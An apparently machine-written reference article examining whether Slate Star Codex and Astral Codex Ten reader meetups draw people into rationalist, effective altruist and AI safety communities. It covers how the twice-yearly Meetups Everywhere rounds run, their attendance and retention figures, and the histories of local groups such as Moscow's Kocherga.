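# Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten meetups as a route into rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety circles

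## The blog, its readers and the communities around it

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote Slate Star Codex, a blog on science, medicine, philosophy, politics and the future, from 2013 to 2020. He has continued it as Astral Codex Ten since January 2021. Its readers meet in person, mostly in parks, cafes and one another's homes. Twice a year, Alexander advertises these meetups in a worldwide round called Meetups Everywhere, which now reaches more than 180 cities. Some readers have gone on to join effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, or to work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. There is much better evidence on how far the blog led them there than on how far the meetups did.

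"Scott Alexander" is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, who practises in the San Francisco Bay Area. From 2006 to 2013 he kept a public journal on LiveJournal, where he posted short pieces about family, travel and his own frustrations. Around 2009 he came across LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to better reasoning, and began to write there too. DirectedEvolution (2026), a LessWrong user who went through the old journal with a web scraper, concluded in *Small posts* that the encounter changed both Alexander's subjects and the form of his posts, and that essays recognizably like his mature ones appeared when he took up daily posting in 2012. He launched Slate Star Codex in February 2013.

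Many posts are long reviews of books or of research on medical or social questions. Others are short stories, or essays on politics and on why people argue as they do. Charity, the treatment of animals and artificial intelligence come up often. "Meditations on Moloch", one of the best-known essays, treats the risk from AI as one case of a wider problem in which people who each act sensibly produce a result that none of them wants. In 2025 Alexander helped the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how the technology might develop. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander noted that he had never worked in the tech industry and attributed his following there to his writing about scientific and technological progress, especially AI.

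The change of name followed a quarrel with that newspaper. In June 2020 Alexander learned that a *New York Times* reporter meant to print his full name, and he took the whole blog down, all 1,557 posts of it by the count he gives in Astral Codex Ten's *Still Alive*. He also left his job, so that his employer would not suffer from the fallout. The old posts were back online within weeks. In January 2021 he published his real name himself and started again on Substack, a platform for newsletters. (Both titles are anagrams of "Scott Alexander", the older one with an "n" missing.)

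The move made the readership easier to count, because Substack tallies subscribers. The latest figure, about 125,000, comes from Slime Mold Time Mold's *Links for August 2026* (2026), a post on a science blog whose writers were appealing for money to support the meetups. Most of these subscribers pay nothing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Subscrive Drive 2024 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2024), Alexander reported that he was gaining some 20,000 unpaid subscribers a year while losing about 500 paying ones. By the time of Astral Codex Ten's *Subscrive Drive '25 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2025), the paid total had been falling since 2022 and had only just begun to level out. He blamed the decline on early supporters whose cards expired or who drifted off after the first year, and on his own request that Substack stop showing visitors its pop-up appeals to subscribe, so it is a poor guide to how many people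 read him. The total number of subscribers is also a loose measure of readership, because some subscribers never open the emails and some regular readers never sign up.

Most information about who the readers are comes from Alexander's surveys. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents, of whom about 5,500 let him publish their answers. In the public results, as Slime Mold Time Mold reports them, 24.8% of respondents had been to at least one meetup and 4.4% went regularly. Both rates are probably lower across the whole readership, because people willing to fill in a long questionnaire for a blog are probably also more willing than most to spend an afternoon with its other readers. The share of subscribers who have ever attended is likely to be well under a quarter. A quarter of 125,000 subscribers would be about 31,000 people, roughly twenty times the 1,476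 that Alexander counted at the worldwide round of 2019 in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective*, though attendance over many years could close some of that gap.

### Three overlapping circles

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 as an offshoot of an earlier group blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky's long series of essays there, known as the Sequences, gave the site its vocabulary. Two recurring ideas are that people should adjust their beliefs in proportion to the evidence, as probability theory prescribes, and that human judgment goes wrong in regular ways that a person can learn to notice. Members want to hold true beliefs and to get better at achieving their goals. The community was at first strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has no membership list, and people belong to it roughly to the extent that they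 read the same things, know one another and call themselves rationalists.

Effective altruism (EA) has more formal institutions. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports local and university groups and runs large conferences called EA Global. People who sign the Giving What We Can pledge promise to give a tenth of their income to effective charities. Others choose jobs by how much good they expect to do, or change what they eat for the sake of farm animals. Part of the movement concentrates on longtermist work, which is aimed at the long-run future. Most of this work tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and a large part of it concerns AI.

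AI safety is a field of work more than a social movement. It includes technical research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and the people who do it work for AI companies such as Anthropic, nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), universities and governments. Many of them came to the subject through LessWrong or effective altruism, where people worried about it long before it became a popular concern. But a machine-learning researcher can take a safety job without having heard of either, and an effective altruist may spend a career on malaria. Evidence that the blog brought people into effective altruism therefore does not by itself show that it brought them into AI safety.

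Alexander writes for people in all three circles, and his readers' meetups have practical ties to those circles. Each meetup in a round also gets a listing on LessWrong. Some of the volunteer organizers already run a LessWrong or EA group, and about a fifth of the meetups in the first round, in 2017, took place under existing rationalist groups. The worldwide coordinator, whose half-joking title is Meetups Czar, has lived on grants from effective altruist funds and unofficially helps LessWrong and EA groups.

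Yet much of the readership is outside these communities. According to *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*, an analysis of that first round, 50% of readers in the 2017 survey explicitly did not identify with LessWrong and 54% explicitly did not identify with effective altruism. The rest were not all members, since readers could also be unsure or feel partly attached. These figures are nine years old, and the blog has since changed its name and platform, but they show that the readership in 2017 was not a branch of either community. They also help explain why the blog might be seen as a way in, since it had a large audience of people who liked the same kind of argument as these communities but had not joined them.

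### The pipeline claim

When Alexander toured meetups across the United States in 2019, several Bay Area effective altruists, including Buck Shlegeris, went with him to meet readers and, as he wrote afterwards, "potentially nudge them into the recruiting pipeline for EA organizations". The full claim about meetups as a route into these circles is that someone reads the blog, attends a meetup, returns to later ones, joins the rationalist or effective altruist community, and finally changes career.

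Each of these steps needs its own evidence because people drop out at every one. About 25% of respondents to the 2025 survey had tried a meetup and 4–5% were regulars, so fewer than one in five of those who had ever attended were going regularly. Retention, the share of newcomers who come back to a later meetup, is a slightly different measure, and the early data on it are thin but discouraging. Only two established groups reported it in 2017, and at best 17% of their new attendees came to the next meeting, according to *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere*. High turnout at one meetup is therefore weak evidence of how many people a group will keep, and mailing list sign-ups are not much better because signing up takes almost no effort.

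The fourth step is harder to measure because people do not always take the steps in order. Organizers in 2017 found that their meetups mixed people who had recently discovered the blog, and even non-readers brought along by friends, with many long-time rationalists who had joined the community before they came to a meetup. Joe Rogero, whom Slime Mold Time Mold cite as one of the meetups' successes, spent years going to an annual rationalist gathering on the East Coast before he started attending the blog's meetups in Philadelphia. He later moved into AI safety communications at MIRI. The meetups may well have helped, but a survey that recorded only "attended a meetup" and "works in AI safety" would miss his earlier involvement. To show that a meetup drew someone into a community, one has to know how involved that person already was.

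Other readers join these circles without going to a meetup. Someone can learn about effective altruism from a post, sign the giving pledge and never meet another reader. Such a case is evidence that the blog brings people into effective altruism, but not that the meetups do.

There is a similar trap in the outcomes. Surveys ask about at least three, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

- Where a person *first heard* of effective altruism is a question about one moment, and it has one answer. The percentage naming a given source is that source's first-heard share.
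- What was important in *getting involved* is a broader question. Respondents may name several such involvement factors, so the percentages add up to more than a hundred and nobody can divide the credit by reading them off.
- Whether a person *changed career* concerns something they did, and it calls for knowing what job they held before, what they do now and why they moved.

In the 2024 EA Survey, a questionnaire for people already in the movement, three times as many respondents named the blog as a factor in their involvement as said they first heard of effective altruism there. Many of them may have heard of the idea elsewhere and been won over by the blog later. Survey questions about careers can also combine intention with action. The 2025 reader survey had a single answer for people who had changed career to work on AI safety and people who were seriously considering it, so the count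 may include many who had not changed career.

Alexander's survey samples readers, so it can show what share of them say they took some further step. The EA Survey samples people already in the movement, so it can show what share of them encountered the blog on the way. A source might account for a large part of a small movement while affecting very few of its own readers, or the other way round. Neither survey can measure the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what people did and what they would have done without the blog or the meetup. This is a serious problem here because the readers were never a random sample of the public. About 30% of them were programmers in 2017, and 7.3% of respondents worked in AI in 2025. Some would surely have become involved in AI safety anyway.

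### What people disagree about

The most enthusiastic view is that meetups are a good place to find talent. Slime Mold Time Mold argue that people who run a local group show every week that they can handle events and manage a small team, and that effective altruist and AI safety organizations already draw on these organizers. On this view, meetups are cheap for what they yield, and those organizations should fund them.

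Others think meetups are for socializing and that recruiting spoils them. Alexander has never gone quite so far, and he took recruiters on tour in 2019. But when he asks for hosts in Astral Codex Ten's *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026), he says that a mainly social group suits his purpose and that one devoted to rationalist or altruist activism does not really fit it.

One can also think highly of the blog but little of the meetups. If Alexander's essays did the persuading, people who attend a meetup and later change career were already moving towards that change before they attended. Even Slime Mold Time Mold concede that the two influences are hard to separate and that Alexander's writing deserves more credit than the coordinator's work.

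Another complaint is that the route brings in too narrow a set of people, which would still apply even if every step of the pipeline worked. Only five meetups in the 2017 round supplied figures on gender, and their attendance was 78% to 100% male. Most people across the round were between about 20 and 35. This was much like the blog's readership as a whole, so a movement that recruits at the meetups should expect to attract similar people.

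## How Meetups Everywhere works and how far it has spread

Alexander will advertise a meetup for almost anyone who can name a place and a time. He keeps the bar low because a city without a volunteer gets no meetup. The number of cities he listed grew from 62 in 2017 to more than 180 in spring 2026. There is far less information on how many people attend and how many return. Most of it comes from organizers' reports on the 2017 and 2019 rounds, and more than a quarter of organizers didn't report in each of those years.

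### From the call for hosts to the survey

A round begins with a post asking readers to host a meetup in their city. Volunteers enter a place, date, time and contact address in an online form and answer a few questions about how excited they are to host. In Astral Codex Ten's call for spring 2026, Alexander set a deadline of March 26, planned to publish the list about a day later, and let hosts choose any day in April or May. The autumn rounds follow the same pattern. In *Meetups Everywhere Fall 2024* (2024), he gave volunteers until August 22, promised the list for the next day, and scheduled the meetups for September and October.

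While the form is open, readers can check a public spreadsheet to see which cities already have a volunteer. In *Fall Meetups Everywhere*, the call for autumn 2025, Alexander explained that he wants people to check because readers in a large city sometimes assume that someone else will host. Nobody signs up, and afterwards they write to say they wish there had been a meetup.

He advertises only one meetup per city, and if two people volunteer, he or the coordinator chooses between them. The criteria have changed since *Meetups Everywhere 2019* (2019), when he gave priority to people he knew well, people who had hosted before and especially any existing group of blog readers, LessWrong users or effective altruists. By autumn 2025 he still leaned towards established groups, but he warned those affiliated with LessWrong or EA that he might prefer a meetup devoted to the blog. In cities without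 a permanent group, he now favours volunteers who want to start one. The older rule would have introduced many new attendees to people who were already rationalists or effective altruists, whereas new attendees are now more likely to meet other readers, who may belong to neither community.

Each entry in the list has a contact, a time, a place and often a link to a local chat group. Hosts can also add notes. In *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026), the Baghdad host asked people to write beforehand because nobody had come to several earlier attempts. The Beijing host did not know whether the city had any other readers. The Tel Aviv organizer pointed out an underground car park where people could shelter from missiles. The theme in Copenhagen was existential risk from AI, though all topics were welcome. The Hobart host planned a joint event with the local effective altruism group, which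 had grown out of an earlier meetup in the series. Alexander may prefer social gatherings, but he still lists groups with these ties to AI safety and effective altruism.

The host brings a sign, labels for name tags and a way to collect email addresses. Alexander advises against a compulsory programme, and people mostly just talk. *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere* gives the fullest description, which covers the first round. Those meetups lasted between an hour and a half and six hours, and most people talked in loose groups of about seven. They discussed the blog, politics, books, programming, AI and existential risk. A newcomer could easily hear about AI safety at one, though nobody recorded how often that happened or what it led to.

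On his 2019 tour, Alexander noticed that people who sat at restaurant or picnic tables talked only to the three or four people nearest them, so he started making everyone get up and move into the rest of the park.

In *SSC Meetups Everywhere*, the 2017 list, Alexander told hosts that arranging a second meeting was ten times easier on the spot than by email afterwards. If hosts do not want to keep organizing, he encourages them to ask the whole gathering for a successor. He argues that people defer to whoever organized the first meetup, and that someone who would never volunteer unprompted may say yes to an open request.

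Afterwards the coordinator sends each host a survey, ideally within a week, and attendees can fill in a separate feedback form. The hosts' head counts go into another public spreadsheet, where the next round's volunteers can see how many people came last time.

### The coordinator and LessWrong

Two people have run the rounds for Alexander. The first, Mingyuan, was the contact for the Chicago meetup in 2017 and Alexander's "Director of Meetups" by 2019. At that time, volunteers offered to host by commenting under the call, and she replied to many of them. She told a host in Pune that the date fell before the list would appear, and the host postponed the meetup by two weeks. She asked a reader in Boone, North Carolina, whether Charlotte, a couple of hours' drive away, would be close enough.

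Her successor is Skyler, from the Boston group. He first appears as the new Meetups Czar in January 2023, according to *Skyler*, his entry in a machine-made index of the blog. On LessWrong he goes by Screwtape. Screwtape and Alexander (2025) posted the autumn 2025 list there, as *Meetups Everywhere 2025*, about two weeks after it came out on the blog.

Skyler collects the sign-ups in his own spreadsheet and uses two short programs to turn it into the text of Alexander's post and a data file for LessWrong. The LessWrong team uses the file to create an event page for each meetup that does not yet have one. The site also has a map of the meetups. According to Alexander's *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021), the team made accounts for all the organizers that year, so that readers could reply to invitations and hosts would be notified. All this saves the volunteers work and gives many readers who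 might never have visited LessWrong a reason to do so, although replying is usually optional and anyone can turn up.

One drawback is that there are now three lists, which can disagree. Hosts can edit only the LessWrong page, and Skyler gets no notice when they do, so someone who relies on the blog may arrive on the wrong day. A group can also be left off by mistake. The autumn 2025 list, published on August 29, omitted a group in North Carolina's Research Triangle that was meeting every week. In an email headed *Meetups Everywhere 2025*, Logan (2025) told readers there that the omission was a clerical error.

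In spring 2026 Alexander warned hosts that Skyler would be slower than usual to reply and to reimburse them for food and name tags. Skyler was still coordinating local events that November. In *Secular Solstice Roundup 2026*, Screwtape (2026) invited organizers to list rationalist groups' midwinter ceremonies and posted details for Boston himself. The job therefore extends well beyond the blog's own meetups.

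### Why Alexander announces rounds twice a year

Alexander gives much the same reason in every recent call. Many readers are vaguely interested in meetups but do not try one until he makes a big deal about it on the blog, and some of those who try one start going regularly. This reflects a coordination problem, in which a dozen people in one city may each be willing to attend a meetup but assume that nobody would come if they held one.

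In the comments on the 2019 call, a reader in Seoul pointed out that Alexander's list of interested readers by city wrongly showed nobody there. The reader had never spoken up because there seemed to be no one to speak to. They offered to host, and the meetup drew four people. In Medellín that year, the host sat alone in a coffee shop with a book, quite happily by their own account, and heard from a second reader a couple of weeks later.

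An organizer quoted in *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere* gave a reason in 2017 for Alexander not to announce meetups more often. The organizer worried that frequent meetups would attract mostly devoted fans, who would form their own community and make the group less inviting to everyone else, while rarer ones would bring a larger and more varied crowd. Nobody has tested this, but it fits the way Alexander uses the rounds, which he aims partly at people who attend only occasionally.

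### The rounds since 2017

Nearly all the city counts come from Alexander's announcements, so they are counts of cities where meetups were planned. He gave the 2018 figure a year later. The only evidence for spring 2022 is a title, "Spring Meetups In Seventy Cities", which appears in *Nick*, another entry in the machine-made index.

| Round | Cities planned | Meetups confirmed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
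| Spring 2017 | 62 | 65 | At least three cities joined late |
| Autumn 2018 | 85 | – | One more meetup on a ship |
| Autumn 2019 | 111 | 81 | Alexander toured the United States |
| 2020 | – | – | Pandemic; no round known |
| Autumn 2021 | 170 | – | Outdoor meetups; tour planned, mostly in Europe |
| Spring 2022 | about 70 | – | |
| Autumn 2022 | – | – | Mingyuan still coordinator |
| Spring 2023 | over 80 | – | Skyler's first round |
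| Autumn 2023 | 169 | – | |
| Spring 2024 | – | – | |
| Autumn 2024 | 171 | – | |
| Spring 2025 | – | – | Largest meetup about 200 people |
| Autumn 2025 | over 180 | – | |
| Spring 2026 | over 180 | – | |
| Autumn 2026 | – | – | No list known |

Most of the growth came before 2022. The number of cities rose from 111 to 170 across the two years without a round. Alexander's quarrel with the *New York Times* brought him a lot of publicity in that period, which may explain part of the increase. The autumn rounds then stayed almost the same size, and *Meetups Everywhere 2024* (2024) listed just one more city than the 2021 round.

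Spring rounds started at less than half the size of the autumn ones and seem to have caught up, though Alexander announced the spring 2026 total in the same words he had used the previous autumn in *Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025), so he may have reused the old number. It is unclear whether there was a round in autumn 2026. A group in Northampton, Massachusetts, still described the rounds as twice-yearly that August, but no list for the autumn has been found.

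The rounds have spread geographically more than the totals indicate. The 2017 list had no city in Africa, only an online meetup on South African time, and none in Asia east of Tel Aviv. In spring 2026 there were four cities in Africa, three in Nigeria, and nineteen in Asia from India to Japan. Many of these meetups are probably very small, since Alexander says those in countries where English is not the main language draw the fewest people.

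A small town adds as much to the count as a large city. The 2021 list included Lusk, Wyoming, population 1,526. One reader who hosted a meetup in a town of 1,500 had only two guests, his wife and a man from 400 miles away, and has not held one since. A list of 180 cities is good evidence that the blog has volunteers in 180 places, but much weaker evidence that it has 180 working groups.

### What organizers reported in 2017

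The first round ran from April 4 to May 20, 2017. An earlier survey had found 69 cities with at least ten readers interested in a meetup. Sixty of those cities held one, as did five others, for the total of 65 in the table. Organizers in 43 of the 65 cities sent in reports. Reported attendance ranged from 3 to about 50 people and averaged 16.7, for a total of about 720.

About half of those who had expressed interest came, twice as many as Alexander had expected. The share ranged from 12% to 100% across cities, but the median was 45% and the mean 48%, so the high turnout was not due to a few packed meetups.

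The other 22 organizers sent nothing. According to the analysis, unsuccessful meetups were probably less likely to report. If the unreported meetups drew five people each, the average for the whole round was about 13, not 16.7. If they averaged the same attendance as the others, total attendance was nearly 1,100.

The turnout figure also leaves out the nine cities where readers were interested but nobody held a meetup. Counting those as zeros would lower the average to about 40%, before any allowance for missing reports. In 2019 Alexander gave organizers a lower estimate, telling them that usually only about a quarter of interested people attend. One commenter pointed out that the list of interested readers was two years old by then.

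Of the 43 cities that reported, 25 (58%) had at least tentative plans to meet again. If none of the cities that didn't report had such plans, the share for the whole round would be 38%. Almost every organizer wrote that people wanted another meetup, but few had arranged anything definite.

The retention figure of at most 17% has the least data behind it, since it comes from only two of the existing rationalist groups that hosted meetups. Some existing groups gained up to 20 new people on the day, while others gained none. At 17%, a group with 20 newcomers would have seen three or four of them again.

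This is a poor basis for a general estimate. It covers only one later meeting, so it misses anyone who skipped a month and then returned, and a round deliberately attracts people who want to come only occasionally. Both groups were also established, so newcomers had to join people who already knew one another. A new group might keep more of its first attendees because they are all strangers, or it might never meet again.

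### What organizers reported in 2019

Alexander wanted to know whether the 2019 round had enlarged the groups. He planned to visit twelve American cities with several effective altruists, and Mingyuan surveyed the organizers of the meetups he could not reach. According to Slate Star Codex's retrospective, organizers confirmed that 81 of the 111 planned meetups had taken place, and Alexander did not know what had happened to the other 30. The 81 include one in Montreal, where the organizer reported an attendance of zero.

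Total attendance was 1,476, or about 18 people per confirmed meetup, but most meetups were much smaller. About twenty had five people or fewer, and another thirty had between five and ten. Boston (140 people), New York (120) and Berkeley (105), all stops on the tour, together drew a quarter of the total. The thirty or so largest meetups must have drawn roughly 70% or more of all attendees.

The figure of 1,476 is a minimum because reports are missing for 30 meetups. If all 30 took place and drew average attendance, the true total was about 2,000. It was probably well below that, because Alexander almost certainly did not visit any of the 30, and some may never have happened.

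He also compared attendance with each group's usual size. The advertised meetups were 2.3 times as large as normal ones overall, 6.1 times as large where he appeared in person and 1.6 times elsewhere. These figures are rough, because many organizers had only a vague idea of their usual attendance, and they leave out the many cities that had no regular group. The gap between 6.1 and 1.6 suggests that much of the extra crowd came to see Alexander. For spring 2026 he expected to attend only the Berkeley and Zagreb meetups, so 1.6 is the better guide to a current round.

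Attendees added 339 names to mailing lists. At the 40 meetups with usable data, the new names averaged 77% of the group's usual attendance (170% on the tour and 58% elsewhere). Alexander thought this implausibly large. The count of 339 is too low because most organizers either had no list or did not report one, and some said they had just asked people for their emails, without giving a number. The 77% is probably too high for a typical group because organizers who keep a list and report on it are likely the ones who try hardest to keep newcomers.

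If people on these lists had come back at the 2017 rate of 17%, a group of ten would have gained about eight names and one returning member. The real gain may have been larger, since people who leave an address are presumably more interested than those who don't. Alexander planned to survey the organizers again a year later to see how many newcomers had stayed. By then there was a pandemic, and his blog had left its old site and not yet opened on its new one. He seems never to have published an answer.

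### Attendance since 2021

Organizers still report head counts, and anyone can look up a city's latest figure in the spreadsheet Alexander links in his calls. But neither he nor the coordinators seem to have published a worldwide total, an average or a retention rate for any round since the blog became Astral Codex Ten. The index entry on Skyler mentions an Organizer Census from about the time he took over, but gives no attendance figures from it.

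For spring 2025, Alexander gave only the range of attendance, from one person (the organizer) to around two hundred. The largest meetups were in big American cities, especially those with universities or technology companies. Adding up the spreadsheet would not give a reliable total either because, as Alexander explains, a blank can mean that a city held no meetup or that the host never sent a number.

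The Sydney organizers report that 10 to 30 people usually come. The Northampton group, which began with the 2018 round, says it usually gets four to six people and occasionally seven or eight, especially during a round. The larger turnout is about 1.5 times the usual one, close to the factor of 1.6 that Alexander found in 2019 for meetups he did not visit, though one small group is not enough to confirm his figure.

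If, as in 2019, about three-quarters of 180 planned meetups took place and drew an average of 14 to 18 people, then very roughly 1,900 to 2,400 people would attend a round, or less than 2% of the blog's 125,000 subscribers. The average of 14 leaves out the three largest meetups of 2019 but includes other cities where Alexander's visit raised attendance, so it may be too high for a round without a tour. Attendance could also be higher than in 2019, since the largest meetup of spring 2025 was bigger than any that year and the blog may now have more readers near each meetup.

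## How reader groups formed outside the Bay Area

A round of Meetups Everywhere gives a city one advertised date. The host largely determines whether readers there are still meeting six months later. Some hosts already ran a LessWrong or rationalist group and took in the blog's readers, as happened at about a fifth of the 2017 meetups. Others held one meetup, found that people wanted more, and kept going. In some cities, readers teamed up with local effective altruists.

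The best descriptions come from organizers' notes in Astral Codex Ten's autumn 2022 meetup list, which covered 205 cities, more than any other round with a known count. The Melbourne group, officially the Less Wrong Melbourne social meetup, met monthly for conversation and beer. Rationality Vienna had about 30 people. Zagreb's LessWrong group kept in touch on Telegram and sometimes met by going to the same party. The blog gave groups like these publicity, but they could exist without it.

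Other groups grew out of the meetup rounds. Tokyo's readers had met monthly since September 2021, the autumn when the rounds resumed after the pandemic. In Kitchener-Waterloo, Ontario, earlier rounds had drawn 8 to 15 people each, and by 2022 a new group was meeting every other Thursday. Forming a group can take several attempts. A commenter on Slate Star Codex's 2019 retrospective hosted a meetup in the first year and got one guest. Eleven people came in the second year, under a different organizer, and a core group formed. Five came in the third year, four of them from the core group.

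Some organizers had ties to effective altruism (EA). Wellington's organizer ran the 2022 meetup with the city's EA group, and the Prague host had an email address at the Czech EA organization. Munich's organizer posted the spring 2026 meetup on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The meetup ran from brunch to a vegan dinner, with an hour in between to discuss Anthropic's research on emotion-like patterns inside its Claude models.

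Sharing a group with related communities makes the most sense in small places. In 2017, *SlateStarCodex Meetups Everywhere* raised the question of whether the blog's groups should stay separate from local EA, LessWrong and sceptics' groups, and noted that in some cities none of these had enough members to function alone.

When a member of a reader group later takes a job in AI safety, the group's origin helps in judging whether the meetups led them there. Someone from an old LessWrong group, or from one that is half effective altruist, may have been heading into the field anyway. Groups that began with a round of Slate Star Codex or Astral Codex Ten meetups are a fairer test of the meetups' influence, but most of them seem to be small.

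### Sofia, Chicago, New York, Vancouver and Moscow

The Sofia group began with the 2021 round of meetups. A year later, six to eight people from a pool of 13 usually came. They held a monthly "Serious Meetup" to discuss a blog post, short story or book, and occasionally met for dinner, a walk or board games. Newcomers could join the group's chat server only after attending in person, which kept out people who liked the idea of a group but never came.

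Chicago's group was already holding monthly meetings in 2019, when a member described them in the comments on the retrospective. Each meeting had a theme and several readings, and someone would open with a question that was hard, perhaps impossible, to answer. For Meetups Everywhere, the group dropped this format and just socialized. That year's meetup was in a gym. The spring 2026 meetup was also in a gym, because one of the people involved owned it.

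New York had a rationalist group years before the first round, but it has struggled more. *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018), a LessWrong essay by a Vancouver organizer, includes remarks by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a member of the New York group. He said that most of its leading early members had moved to Berkeley and that the group had collapsed for years before it recovered. He added that two more vital people had just left for Berkeley and that New York had nearly lost its only group space as a result. In the comments on the essay, one New Yorker said they were hosting the meetup in an apartment. Another was delighted with how things were going and said that since March they had met several new people, found a second venue in a penthouse and hosted a famous writer. The following year, when Alexander visited, the city's meetup was one of the largest of the round.

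The Vancouver organizer's group nearly ceased to exist. Around 2013 some members attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Bay Area nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. They came home enthusiastic but soon became discouraged because they felt that nothing at home could compare. Many moved to the city's effective altruist organizations, and the rest lost touch with the rationalists altogether. The group recovered only when it made its own development its mission, and by the summer of 2018 it was meeting far more often. In the 2022 round of meetups, Vancouver's hosts offered everyone a sushi lunch and pointed newcomers to separate online groups for rationalism and effective altruism.

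The Moscow group was the most ambitious, although it came from LessWrong and owed little to the blog beyond some translated posts. According to *We Don't Drink Vodka (LW Moscow report)*, it began in May 2012, held its first meetings in a Subway restaurant and grew from 5 people to 17. Slava Matyukhin, a programmer who joined in January 2013, got it a room at his employer, the internet company Yandex. By mid-2014 meetups drew 30 to 40 people, and occasionally 50. Some key members later left after a quarrel.

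In September 2015 Matyukhin opened a venue called Kocherga ("fireplace poker") in a four-room semi-basement. It was an "anticafe", where visitors pay by the minute and get coffee, biscuits and events for free. He paid for it with a stock bonus worth between $50,000 and $100,000. In *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* (2018) he reported 40 to 50 events a month and at least 150 different visitors. More than 150 people had taken its courses in three years. He turned away art classes and poetry evenings, although they would have brought in money, because he wanted people interested in rationality. Kocherga was losing $1,000 to $3,000 a month, had enough cash for two or three more months, and rented from a landlord who was trying to sell the building.

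The next spring, Kocherga got help from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund. Its grant report, *April 2019* (2019), lists $50,000 for Kocherga and puts attendance at roughly 100 a week. The fund called the venue financially self-sustaining. That is hard to reconcile with Matyukhin's accounts or with his application, which asked for help with current expenses until Kocherga could turn a profit.

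In a later comment on LessWrong, Matyukhin wrote that Kocherga's venue closed during the pandemic and the group carried on online for two years. He left Russia after the war in Ukraine began, and the project was mostly dead from then on. Few groups have had to face both a pandemic and a war, so Kocherga's end is weak evidence about whether such a venue can work. It does show the risk of fixed costs, since Kocherga had rent and wages to pay, while a group that meets in someone's gym or living room can stop for a year and start again.

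### What kept a group going

Most groups depend on one or two people. In 2022 the Perth organizer was running one meetup a year and asked for someone else to take over. Brisbane's readers used to meet monthly, but by then they met only when there was a round. Hyderabad had a three-month-old group that was working through articles and CFAR exercises. In autumn 2025 a reader wrote from the city's advertised meeting place that nobody was there, once again. Denver's organizers forgot to sign up for the autumn 2025 round, but their meeting on the first Wednesday of the month went ahead anyway.

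Moscow dealt with this dependence better than most. Several people shared the work of running the Sunday meetups, so Matyukhin no longer had to make sure they happened. He also handed on activities he had started. After he ran two one-day trainings in nonviolent communication, a participant took over the subject and held weekly sessions for more than a year.

Fewer people seem willing to start a group than to attend one. In 2019 Alexander noticed that the ratio of women to men was almost twice as high among organizers as among readers in his survey. When he asked for a volunteer in a city without a group, a woman usually came forward. He concluded that many cities had enough interested readers for a group but lacked something else, which he guessed was social initiative. If he was right, asking for hosts would do more to start groups in those cities than gaining subscribers would.

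How often to meet is less clear. One commenter on the retrospective said their group grew quickly and became closer after it went from one meetup a week to two, one for discussion and one for a casual meal. People who missed the first could catch the second, and conversations carried over. Another commenter, who had belonged to many clubs, thought twice a week was a lot to ask and that consistency and having enough people mattered more. Ottawa's group met every Friday, which let it try different kinds of events. The Paris group met only every three months and drew about 20 people. Meeting often probably helps regulars become closer friends, but it needs an organizer with a lot of free time.

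The commenter whose group met twice a week also said that fear of being one of only two people at a meetup had kept others away in the past, which is the problem the rounds are meant to solve. Meetups in small towns can also draw a reasonable number of people. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten's autumn 2025 list, someone recalled about ten people at a meetup in Cavendish, Vermont, a town of roughly a thousand. A few worked at a research laboratory there, and a few others were willing to drive.

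Groups also need something to do once small talk runs out. The Stockholm group chose a well-regarded rationalist article for each meeting. Members would spend a few minutes agreeing that it was very wise, then move on to more interesting topics. The Washington, DC, meetup led to separate gaming sessions, museum visits and short hikes.

### Group houses

On his 2019 tour, Alexander came to see group houses, where members of the community live together, as important centres of local life. He wrote that cities with rationalist group houses had much closer communities than cities without them, even where both had good meetups. Many meetups felt superficial to him because people talked about their jobs or a favourite post and then went home. In some cities, members were still mourning the loss of their main house and what they could no longer do without it.

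He spent about an evening in each city and mostly visited the largest groups. It is also easy to confuse cause and effect, because a city needs a fair number of committed people before it can fill a house. Vancouver went from two rationalist houses to four in about six months in 2018, while its meetups were multiplying. The houses may have helped the group grow, or they may have found tenants because it was already growing.

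Several of his readers were sceptical. One with organizing experience said that people who can afford their own place usually prefer privacy, while those who can't have little money to put into a group house. This reader thought group houses do well in places like San Francisco because rents are so high that even well-paid people share, and that other cities would do better with a coffee shop or a shared workspace. Another reader, whose active group had no houses, asked what went on in them that the group was missing. A third saw how a house helped people find somewhere to live, but asked what else it offered that friends living apart could not.

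Mingyuan, the meetup coordinator, answered from her experience of living in a Bay Area group house for more than two years. By her count, the area had over 40 rationalist houses. People went to each other's parties, borrowed tools, moved between houses when they wanted a change and ran into friends at the grocery store. Her housemates had become like family. Much of this depends on having dozens of houses close together, and a single house in a smaller city would not provide it.

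Starting a group house is riskier than hosting a meetup, where poor attendance wastes only an afternoon. In Manchester, England, a rationalist called for a new community outside the Bay Area and set up a group house to start it. In an update to *The Craft and the Community, a Post-Mortem and Resurrection*, the founder declared the project doomed and reported that housemates had left without notice, owing about £3,000 in rent and bills that the founder had to cover.

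### The pull of the Bay Area

Many rationalists outside the Bay Area have complained that their most committed members, who are often the ones running the group, move there. They go mainly for jobs. According to LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*, the organization now called MIRI moved there in 2005, the charity evaluator GiveWell followed from New York in 2013, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, arrived in 2016. (80,000 Hours has since left.) Mowshowitz started the public argument with *What Is Rationalist Berkeley's Community Culture?* (2017), which observed that rationalists were building their physical community in Berkeley and urged them to watch closely what kind of culture they created. Organizers elsewhere replied with stories about what they had lost as a result.

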